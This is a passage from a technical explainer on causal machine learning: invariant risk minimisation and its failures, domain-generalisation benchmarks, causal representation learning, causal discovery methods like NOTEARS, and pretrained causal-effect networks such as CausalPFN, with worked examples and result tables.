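Only the rule based on the cause stays the same across environments, but its average squared error is 10 or 20, while the rule that uses both variables has an error below 1. Ordinary training pools the environments and minimises the average error, so it will rely almost entirely on the effect, X₂. If somebody then holds X₂ at a fixed value, the learned rule no longer predicts well, but the causal rule still works.

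Stability across environments suggests that a variable is a cause but doesn't prove it, because a reliable symptom can be just as stable. Arjovsky and colleagues call invariance the main feature of causation, partly because laws such as PV = nRT hold under very different conditions but are hard to draw as a causal graph. However, an invariant law may not be enough to predict the effect of an intervention. The gas law holds whenever somebody squeezes a gas, but it doesn't determine whether the pressure, the temperature or both will rise.

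### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching for a stable set of variables is impractical with photographs. The number of possible sets doubles with each added variable, so 30 variables already give more than a billion sets. Single pixels are also not sensible causes of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a neural network to construct the stable features itself. In their example, a network has to tell cows from camels. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. But if 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the difference shows that the relation between cows and grass isn't stable.

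Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits the network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let Rᵉ be the average error in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to minimise

Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment.

This is too hard to solve directly, so in practice Φ makes the prediction itself and the condition becomes a penalty:

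Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

The slope is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 wouldn't reduce the error in that environment. The setting λ determines how much a zero slope counts compared with accuracy.

To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues labelled handwritten digits "low" (0 to 4) or "high" (5 to 9), then reversed a quarter of the labels at random. A digit's shape therefore predicts its label correctly 75% of the time. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

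We can see what the penalty does by coding label, colour and shape as +1 or −1 and comparing two rules, one that predicts the label as a multiple of the colour and one that predicts it as a multiple of the shape. The best multiple of the colour is 0.6 in the first training environment, 0.8 in the second, and 0.7 for both together. The best multiple of the shape is 0.5 in every environment.

| | Error, first environment | Error, second environment | Penalty before multiplying by λ | Error, test environment |
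|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.039 | 2.61 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Without the penalty, the colour rule has a lower total than the shape rule, 1.02 compared with 1.50. With λ = 20, the colour rule's total rises to 1.80, and the shape rule has the lower total.

The real networks behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM gave 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network given only grey digits.

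### When the unstable features get through

The penalty measures only whether rescaling the predictions would help, so a rule that uses colour can still pass. Suppose the researchers had reversed only 10% of the labels, so that shape was right 90% of the time. The rule 0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour then has zero penalty in every environment, however colour relates to the label. Its errors in the two training environments are 0.30 and 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the best rule based on shape alone, so the practical version of IRM favours it whatever the value of λ. In the test environment its error rises to 0.76. Because shape has the larger weight, the rule would still give the same yes-or-no answers as shape alone, but its confidence would be badly misplaced. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of the practical version on variants of the digit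 task, which were clearest when colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a problem that also affects the original objective. Suppose pictures of cows have an average greenness of 3 and brightness of 1 in one country, and 1 and 2 in another, while the averages for camels are the negatives of these values. Neither feature is stable, but greenness plus twice the brightness averages 5 for cows in both countries and −5 for camels, so a classifier using this sum satisfies IRM's condition. In a third country, where the averages for cows are 2 and −1, the sum averages 0 and can't distinguish cows from camels.

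Data from that third country would have exposed the coincidence, but with three background features there would be another coincidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that when the observations are a linear mixture of the features, IRM's best solution ignores the unstable features only if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, it uses them and has a lower training error than the ideal stable predictor. Photographs have many background features, but few datasets have more than a handful of environments.

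When the mixture is not linear, more environments may not help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses the stable features on nearly all the training data and switches to the unstable ones for inputs that look different. Its penalty is almost zero because such inputs are rare in training. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves just like an ordinarily trained network, and if the unstable correlations are reversed there, it is wrong almost every time. IRM's objective therefore does little to rule out this predictor, although the construction doesn't show that training would find it. The same arguments apply to several later variants of IRM, including the risk extrapolation method of Krueger and colleagues.

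### Benchmarks against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, also ran the best-known test of it. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they trained 45,900 networks to compare IRM, ordinary training and seven other methods on seven image datasets. They tested each network on an environment it had not been trained on. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

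The result for IRM depended heavily on how they chose settings such as λ:

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary | Coloured digits: IRM | All seven datasets: ordinary | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
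| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM is clearly better only on coloured digits, and only when developers can use data from the test environment to choose the settings. Developers who have that data have little need for a method designed for unknown environments.

The comparison didn't quite test what IRM is for because, apart from coloured digits, the datasets change the style or place of the pictures, for example from photographs to cartoons, and don't reverse a misleading correlation. *Spawrious* (2023) makes this criticism of the benchmark and provides pictures that do contain such correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues had also given a reason to expect ordinary training to do well on many image datasets. People usually label a picture by looking at it, so the label depends on the pixels in much the same way everywhere. An X-ray labelled from a biopsy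 is different because its label doesn't come from looking at the picture.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested methods of this kind more fairly, using medical data with artificial misleading correlations. The methods improved significantly on ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than ordinary training on data without the correlation.

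No single method has taken IRM's place. PACS, one of the seven datasets, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists PACS scores of 85.5% for ordinary training, 83.5% for IRM and 86.5% for a method from 2025. Larger gains have come from networks already trained on huge collections of images. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) used features from such networks and reached 98.6% with one of them. Telling the classifier which style each picture came from helped with medium-sized networks but added little with the largest. The collections used to train these networks probably include many cartoons and sketches, so the test environments may not be new to them. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned stable features.

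Specialised methods can still help on particular tasks. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine, for instance, video and sound. They compared ordinary training with eight recent methods, not including IRM. They called the improvements marginal, but they varied by task. The best method beat ordinary training by less than one point at judging sentiment, by about five at recognising kitchen activities from video, sound and motion, and by about eight at diagnosing faults in motors. The same method was best at sentiment and motors, but another was best at kitchen activities, and a third that did very well at kitchen activities came last on motors. The best method for motors reached only 78%, compared with nearly 100% for a network trained on data from the test conditions.

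### How fast a causal model adapts

A learner could also exploit stable mechanisms by adapting quickly when conditions change. Suppose a model of Dutch weather stations consists of the distribution of their altitudes and the temperature expected at each altitude. Adapting it to Austria requires updating only the distribution of altitudes. A model that consists of the distribution of temperatures and the altitude expected at each temperature would require changes to both parts.

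Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that the correct causal model always adapts fastest to a change. If so, a learner could find the direction of causation by training a model for each direction and seeing which adapts faster. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that the conjecture is only partly true.

When a cause and an effect can each take K values, a change in the distribution of the cause requires the causal model to adjust K numbers and the reversed model to adjust K² + K. For K = 20, that is 20 numbers for the causal model and 420 for the reversed one. Le Priol and colleagues proved that the reversed model also starts at least K times as far from its new best setting, measured by squared distance, which largely determines how fast it adapts.

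The causal model can lose its advantage if somebody intervenes on the effect instead. It then has to change its prediction for every value of the cause, and in some cases the reversed model is closer to its new best setting. In simulations with K = 20, the reversed model adapted faster after such interventions with one way of generating the random systems, although the causal model was still faster on average across equal numbers of interventions on the cause and the effect. With another way, the causal model had a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after interventions on the effect. Adaptation speed is therefore useful evidence about causal direction only if the learner has some idea of which variable the interventions affected.

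### Recovering the variables from raw data

Le Priol and colleagues knew that their system had two variables, but a robot with a camera gets only pixels. In 2021 Bernhard Schölkopf, Francesco Locatello, Bengio and others proposed a research programme called causal representation learning, in which the learner recovers the causal variables, such as the positions of objects, from raw data. Researchers could then apply causal methods to images, and the model might work better under new conditions because only a few of its mechanisms would have to change.

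Locatello and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that unlabelled data can't determine such variables without further assumptions. Two lamps show why. Suppose a red lamp and a blue lamp vary in brightness independently, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Call their deviations from the average r and b. Now define two other variables:

u = (r + b)/√2 and v = (r − b)/√2.

These are also independent and normal with the same spread. Anyone who knows u and v can work out r and b, so every picture that depends on the lamps can also be described as depending on u and v. The two descriptions fit any collection of pictures equally well, just as the two coin models fit the same record.

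Interventions can distinguish r and b from u and v. Turning up the red lamp by one unit changes r but not b, whereas it changes both u and v by 0.71. Turning up the blue lamp also changes both u and v. A learner that has pictures from both new environments, and assumes that each intervention affects only one variable, can therefore rule out u and v.

It is still unknown which variable to call "red" or what units to use. Kori and Russo argue that exact recovery is rarely the right aim, because models that differ only in labels or units can lead to the same predictions and decisions.

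Researchers have proved many results of this kind under different assumptions. Simon Buchholz and colleagues showed in 2023 that a learner can recover the variables and the causal graph if the variables affect one another linearly with normal noise, a fixed, possibly nonlinear function turns them into observations, and for each variable, there is one environment with an intervention on it. The proof assumes unlimited data, and most tests of these methods have used simulated data that satisfy the assumptions.

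### A test with real light

*The Causal Chambers* (2024) introduced small laboratory devices that allow a more realistic test, because researchers can intervene on them and know what causes what. In one device, a light tunnel, a computer sets the brightness of red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarising filters. A camera and several sensors record the result. The amount of light that passes through both filters is approximately proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them.

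In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used the tunnel to test whether three methods could recover the five settings from the recordings. The recordings contained the necessary information, since an ordinary network trained on labelled images could recover all five.

The method of Buchholz and colleagues received 60,000 images, including images from an intervention on each setting. Its recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.29 with the true settings, and its causal graph differed from the true one by an average of 7.6 arrows, when five variables can have at most ten. Retraining it from other random starting weights gave very different graphs. On noise-free images from a simulator, the correlation was 0.89 and the graph differed by two arrows, so noise from the real camera and lights probably caused the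 poor results.

The second method compares different kinds of recordings that share some causes. It recovered the colours from the images and light sensors, but not the filter angles, even when one of the recordings measured an angle almost perfectly. The third, CITRIS, uses sequences labelled with the setting somebody changed at each step. It failed on both real and simulated images.

Gamella and colleagues checked their code on the original simulated tasks and tried many configurations, but they couldn't rule out that another network design would have done better. They also trained CITRIS without a selection step from the original study, because that step needs the true settings. Omitting this step makes the test harder but closer to real use, where those settings are unknown.

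The test covers only how causes produce images. The researchers generated the causal relations among the five settings by computer to fit each method's assumptions, so real relations might cause further problems. A method that fails on five lights and filters is unlikely to recover the causes in a video of a busy street.

### Adding causal variables to world models

A robot's world model has to predict what will happen after each of the robot's actions. Kori and Russo point out that even a model with the right variables may mispredict this if it learns from recorded behaviour. Suppose a human operator pushed blocks only when they looked loose, and the model's variables don't include looseness. The model will then overestimate how far a push moves a block. It predicts the true effects of actions only if the recorded actions were random, or if its variables include everything that influenced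 both the action and the result.

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, added a causal layer to existing world models. The layer rearranges a model's internal variables so that they affect one another through a causal graph without loops. To test it, they changed something in a simulated scene, such as the position of one of three mutually attracting bodies, and ran the simulation forward. The world model had to pick the correct result from a set of candidates.

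The tests covered eight models in four simulated settings. The proportion of correct picks rose in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and setting, stayed the same in one and fell in ten. The largest gain was in the three-body setting, where one model improved from 11% to 41%. Predictions without an intervention sometimes got much worse over longer periods. In the chemistry setting, one model's accuracy ten steps ahead fell from 78% to 25%.

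Ding and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, using one model in the three-body setting. This gives the best indication of how much the causal structure contributes:

| | Correct picks after an intervention | Average of 1/rank of the correct result after an intervention | Correct picks without an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 0.530 | 88% |
| Full method | 31.0% | 0.522 | 91% |
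| Full method without the causal layer | 27.7% | 0.501 | 80% |

Removing the causal layer loses only 3.3 of the 19.5 points gained after interventions, so most of the improvement must come from other changes to the training. The layer matters more for predictions without an intervention, which are not what a causal layer is mainly for. On the ranking measure, the full method is slightly worse than the original model. The gain is also uncertain, because the same model with the causal layer picked correctly only 15% of the time in the main comparison.

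Ding and colleagues gave the causal layer the simulator's true states during training, such as the bodies' positions and velocities, so it didn't have to discover the variables from images alone, the step that failed in the light tunnel. When they left out these states, correct picks without an intervention fell from 91% to 9%.

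## Networks that are given a causal graph or trained to estimate effects

Hospital records and economic surveys come with named variables, such as age, dose and income. Researchers who use them don't have to recover the variables from raw data, the step that failed in the light tunnel, but they still need to know which variables affect which. They can try to learn the causal graph from the data or get it from an expert. More recently, some have trained networks on so many simulated causal systems that nobody has to specify a graph for each new problem.

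### Learning the graph from data

The oldest methods test which variables are independent. Suppose a city's records cover rain, slippery roads and accidents, and rain causes accidents only by making the roads slippery. A program starts by connecting every pair of variables. Rain and accidents are correlated, but not among days with equally slippery roads, so the program removes the line between them. As in the Corr2Cause questions, the two remaining lines fit several graphs, because independence tests reveal an arrow's direction only in certain patterns.

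Other methods score each graph by how well it fits the data. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops, far too many to score one by one. NOTEARS, a method from 2018, replaces this search with the kind of gradual adjustment that trains a neural network. It gives every possible arrow a weight and adjusts the weights so that each variable's parents predict it with a small squared error. To rule out loops, it requires

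h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0,

where W is the table of weights, W ∘ W is the same table with every weight squared, and d is the number of variables. The function h in effect adds up the strengths of all the loops. For two variables with arrows of weight a and b in opposite directions, it equals 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. Because h changes smoothly, the program can follow its slope towards a graph without loops.

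NOTEARS did very well on simulated data, but Reisach and colleagues showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that such tests can be easy to game. In a typical simulation of a DAG (a graph of arrows without loops), each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus fresh noise, so variance builds up along the arrows. A program can then guess an arrow's direction by checking which of the two variables varies more.

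A two-variable example shows how a method that minimises squared error benefits from this. X has variance 1, and Y is X plus noise of variance 1. The total error is the variance of the variable without a parent plus the error in predicting the other from it.

| | Error with X → Y | Error with Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| X in units a tenth the size | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 |
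| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

The method picks the correct causal arrow when X is recorded in centimetres but the wrong one when X is recorded in millimetres, even though the causal relationship is the same.

*Composable Causality* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. On simulated time series, it compares DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for such data, with a simple rule that sorts the variables by variance and with the same rule using a random order. The F1 score in the table is 1 if a method finds every arrow and reports no false ones.

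| | Original scale | Rescaled to equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sorting by variance | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Even a random order scores well, because any arrow between two moments must run from the earlier to the later. For the remaining arrows, DYNOTEARS did little better than chance once the variances were equal. It had relied on differences in variance as a shortcut, much as the pneumonia network relied on signs of the hospital.

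Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2025), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, object that graphs learned from real data hardly ever pass all their own independence tests. They could not find a paper with a graph that did. This standard is too strict. If a correct graph implies 100 independences and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five tests will fail, and the chance that all of them pass is only 0.6% if the tests are unrelated. A fairer standard is whether more tests fail than chance would explain. It is harder to answer their other objection, that many of these methods assume the data include every common cause, which is rarely true outside a laboratory.

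### Filling in the equations of a known graph

An expert who can draw the causal graph may not know the equations that relate its variables. A neural causal model uses one network for each variable, with the variable's parents and some random noise as inputs. Developers train the networks together until the model generates data like the observations. To predict the result of setting a variable to a fixed value, they replace the network for that variable with a constant, as in any structural causal model. They don't have to assume in advance whether, for example, a drug's effect keeps rising with the dose or levels off.

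Somebody still has to supply the graph. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) cites a proof that an effect is identifiable among neural causal models exactly when it is identifiable among structural causal models in general. So the networks' flexibility doesn't make an effect identifiable if it can't be identified from the graph and the data.

The proof comes with a practical test. Developers train two models to fit the same data, one making the effect as large as possible and the other making it as small as possible. For the two coins that agree in 80% of cases, if the graph has an arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause, both models will put P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) at about 0.8. If the graph also allows a hidden common cause, one model can reach 0.9 and the other 0.4, the highest and lowest values the data allow. Real data are finite, so the two answers never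 match exactly, and developers need a statistical test to decide whether they are close enough.

### What causal knowledge adds for agents

Two studies from July 2026 tested whether causal knowledge helps agents. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated robots to imitate an expert's movements through a maze. In one version, the robot is a four-legged "ant" and a hidden wind blows through the maze. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs.

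The compass affects nothing, but its reading correlates with the expert's turns in the recordings. An imitator may therefore learn to turn right whenever the compass points east, which works only while the wind stays the same. In a second version, a humanoid robot walks through hidden earth tremors that disturb its vibration sensor.

Tagor and colleagues worked out from the causal diagram which inputs an imitator can safely use, which excluded the compass and the vibration sensor. They trained four kinds of imitator with the safe inputs and four with all the current readings, then changed the wind or the tremors. The table shows how often the robots reached the goal.

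| | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Best causal imitator | 90.7% | 58.9% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Worst causal imitator | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Best non-causal imitator | 0% | 0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

During training, when the wind was the same as in the recordings, the versions with and without causal selection earned similar rewards, so a developer who tested them only in those conditions would have had no warning of a problem. We can learn little from the large humanoid maze, because even the expert nearly always failed there. The wide gap between the best and worst causal imitators also shows that choosing the right inputs isn't enough. The weakest method could not learn such long routes.

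The comparison isn't quite clean, because the causal imitators also received readings from the last few moments. But a lack of memory can't explain why the others failed after the wind changed, since they had done just as well before. A more important limit is that Tagor and colleagues knew the diagram because they had built the simulator. In the ant maze, the diagram mainly helped by ruling out one sensor, and an engineer who knew that wind disturbs the compass could have done the same without it. A diagram would be more useful in a system with hundreds of sensors, but also harder to draw.

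Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) had to learn the causal graph in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. They trained world models on recordings of several agents that coordinate, for example to pass each other in a narrow corridor. Because the agents follow a common plan, a model may learn the effects of one agent's intentions as if they were part of the corridor's physics. Ghosh and colleagues therefore replaced a share σ of the expert's behaviour with random actions. They ran independence tests on the recordings and turned the results into a "causal mask", which weights each input according to the evidence that it is a cause.

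Across 1,240 trained models, the random actions mattered far more than the mask. Raising σ reduced the models' errors under an unfamiliar, adversarial style of play by up to a factor of 100, whereas adding recordings with the same σ made little difference. Random actions improved both the graphs and the predictions, which was the only reason models with more accurate graphs predicted better. When the models could observe everything, they did as well without the mask as with it. The mask helped when they observed only part of the scene or when the layout changed, and a corrupted mask was worse than none.

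The success without a mask fits the result for Pangu-Weather, whose inputs also included most of the causes of the next state. Random actions help because they make the agents try things that the expert never would, and they break the link between an action and the intention behind it. But the number of recordings needed grows quickly with the number of agents. In Ghosh and colleagues' analysis, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Nσⁿ) for N recordings and n agents. With σ at 0.1, going from two agents to four would require 100 times as many recordings for the same accuracy. Cars in traffic can't take random actions, so prior causal knowledge would be much more useful there.

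### Training on millions of simulated experiments

In all these cases, somebody has to find a graph or run experiments for each new system. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, tried to avoid this by training one network on millions of artificial systems. The training repeats four steps:

1. A program makes up a structural causal model at random.
2. It generates an observational dataset D from the model.
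3. It intervenes on a treatment t in the same model and records the outcome y for a person with characteristics x.
4. The network receives D, x and t, and training adjusts its weights to reduce −log q(y | do(t), x, D), where q is the probability it gave to the true outcome.

Each training example is thus a whole dataset and the result of an experiment on the system that produced it. After training, a user gives the network a real dataset, and it predicts the outcome of the intervention without changing its weights. Do-PFN is tiny by current standards, with 7.3 million parameters, and took 48 hours to train on one graphics card.

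To check that the simulated interventions were responsible for the results, Robertson and colleagues trained a second network, Dont-PFN, on the same systems to predict outcomes without interventions. They tested both networks on six types of causal graph, with 100 new simulated datasets for each. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN and came close to methods that were given the true graph. In one of the six types, a hidden confounder makes the effect impossible to determine, and Do-PFN's predictions were appropriately very uncertain.

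### How the answer depends on the simulations

Such a network's answer for the two-coin record depends only on the mix of simulated systems, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose half of the simulated systems that could produce this record are direct models, in which P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8, and half are common-cause models, in which it is 0.5. The best prediction is then 0.65. If nine tenths are direct models, it is 0.77. A longer record doesn't change either prediction, because both models fit it equally well.

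Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *CausalPFN*. As the dataset grows, the average prediction of an ideally trained network approaches the true effect if and only if the prior makes the effect identifiable. They therefore left hidden confounders out of their simulations. In the coin example, this assumption allows only the direct model, so CausalPFN would answer 0.8 with high confidence. That answer is badly wrong if the assumption is false, and users can't check the assumption from the data.

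Bynum and colleagues propose accepting this dependence and defining identifiability relative to a prior. On their definition, an effect is identifiable if a computer search finds a procedure that nearly always estimates it to within a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.15, the effect in the coin example would be identifiable, because 0.65 is within that margin of both 0.8 and 0.5. This is a sensible standard for someone who needs only a rough answer and trusts the prior, but whether an effect meets it depends heavily on the margin and the prior.

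### Benchmark results

Balazadeh and colleagues reported that CausalPFN had the best average rank on 310 standard tasks. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) compared CausalPFN, which Cresswell also worked on, with two other networks, Do-PFN and CausalFM, and with several conventional methods. The task was to estimate how much a job-training programme raised earnings. The data combined real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes, so the true effects were known. The comparison groups came from two American surveys, the CPS and the PSID. The conventional method in the table fits one model to people who had the training and another to people who didn't, then subtracts the second model's predictions from the first's.

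| | Error in the average effect, CPS | Error in the average effect, PSID | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Two separate models | 28% | 4% | 1,803 seconds |

CausalPFN and the two-model method estimated effects on individuals almost equally well. Do-PFN and CausalFM recovered only a small part of the average effect. The benchmark suits CausalPFN because it was designed without hidden confounders, as CausalPFN assumes. Part of the difference in speed comes from Stith and colleagues' choice to allow 15 minutes of tuning for each of the two conventional models.

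Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) devised a harder test in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*. They simulated 40 systems and gave the estimators four versions of the data from each, all with the same true effects. Each version included either the confounder, noisy measurements of it, a variable through which the treatment works, or an instrument, such as a coin flip that affects the outcome only by affecting who gets treated. Each version requires a different formula for calculating the effect.

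None of the three pre-trained estimators was best in all four cases. CausalFM was best in the case with an instrumental variable. In the other three, the best method combined TabPFN, a network trained only to predict, with a formula that the researchers chose to suit the available variables. This gives some support to Pearl's view that machine learning should supplement causal inference, although Do-PFN and CausalPFN were at a disadvantage because their input didn't specify the extra variable's role and their training hadn't covered all four cases.

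Jung and colleagues also reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome. This left the true effects unchanged, but CausalPFN's estimates moved considerably. When they doubled the true effects, Do-PFN's estimates did not increase as much. The networks had therefore not learned a general method for separating a treatment's effect from everything else.

Another test used data from three real trials, with outcomes measured before the treatment began, so the true effect had to be zero. CausalFM had the smallest errors of the three pre-trained estimators in every trial. But Stith and colleagues had found that CausalFM underestimates effects, a tendency that makes its errors smaller when the true effect is zero.

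*Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) tested networks like TabPFN as predictors within standard statistical methods. The networks did well in simple settings, but in other settings they seemed to memorise who had received the treatment instead of estimating how likely each person was to receive it.

Newer networks are designed to reduce the dependence on the prior or make it visible. Stith and colleagues describe some that accept partial knowledge of the graph, which improves their estimates considerably, and others that give a range when the data don't determine the effect. Several output the causal graph itself. These also need varied training, since an early one did poorly on types of causal structure missing from its training.

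### What this means for Pearl's charge

These networks are trained only to fit a curve from inputs to outputs, but CausalPFN can still estimate the effect of an intervention well from purely observational data.

This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the missing information comes from the simulator. Pearl could say, as he does of language models, that the input already came from a higher level of the hierarchy. But the simulated systems contain no facts about job training or any other real treatment. The network learns from them how to estimate an effect from data, then applies this to subjects that weren't in its training. Statisticians used to choose what to adjust for, and here the network does something equivalent without anyone writing down a rule.

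How it does so is unclear. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Do-PFN may first work out the causal graph and then adjust correctly, but they haven't looked inside the network to check. *DCD-PFN* (2026), which introduces a network for finding graphs, describes the approach of Do-PFN and CausalFM as "black-box fitting". CausalPFN's response to the reversed confounder suggests that its procedure at best approximates the statistician's.

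A causal graph also shows its assumptions, so a physician can dispute them. CausalPFN assumes there are no hidden confounders, as a graph without them does, but it returns only an estimate and a measure of uncertainty, which doesn't cover the possibility that this assumption is false. A user who doesn't know how its developers built the simulations can't see which assumption to dispute.
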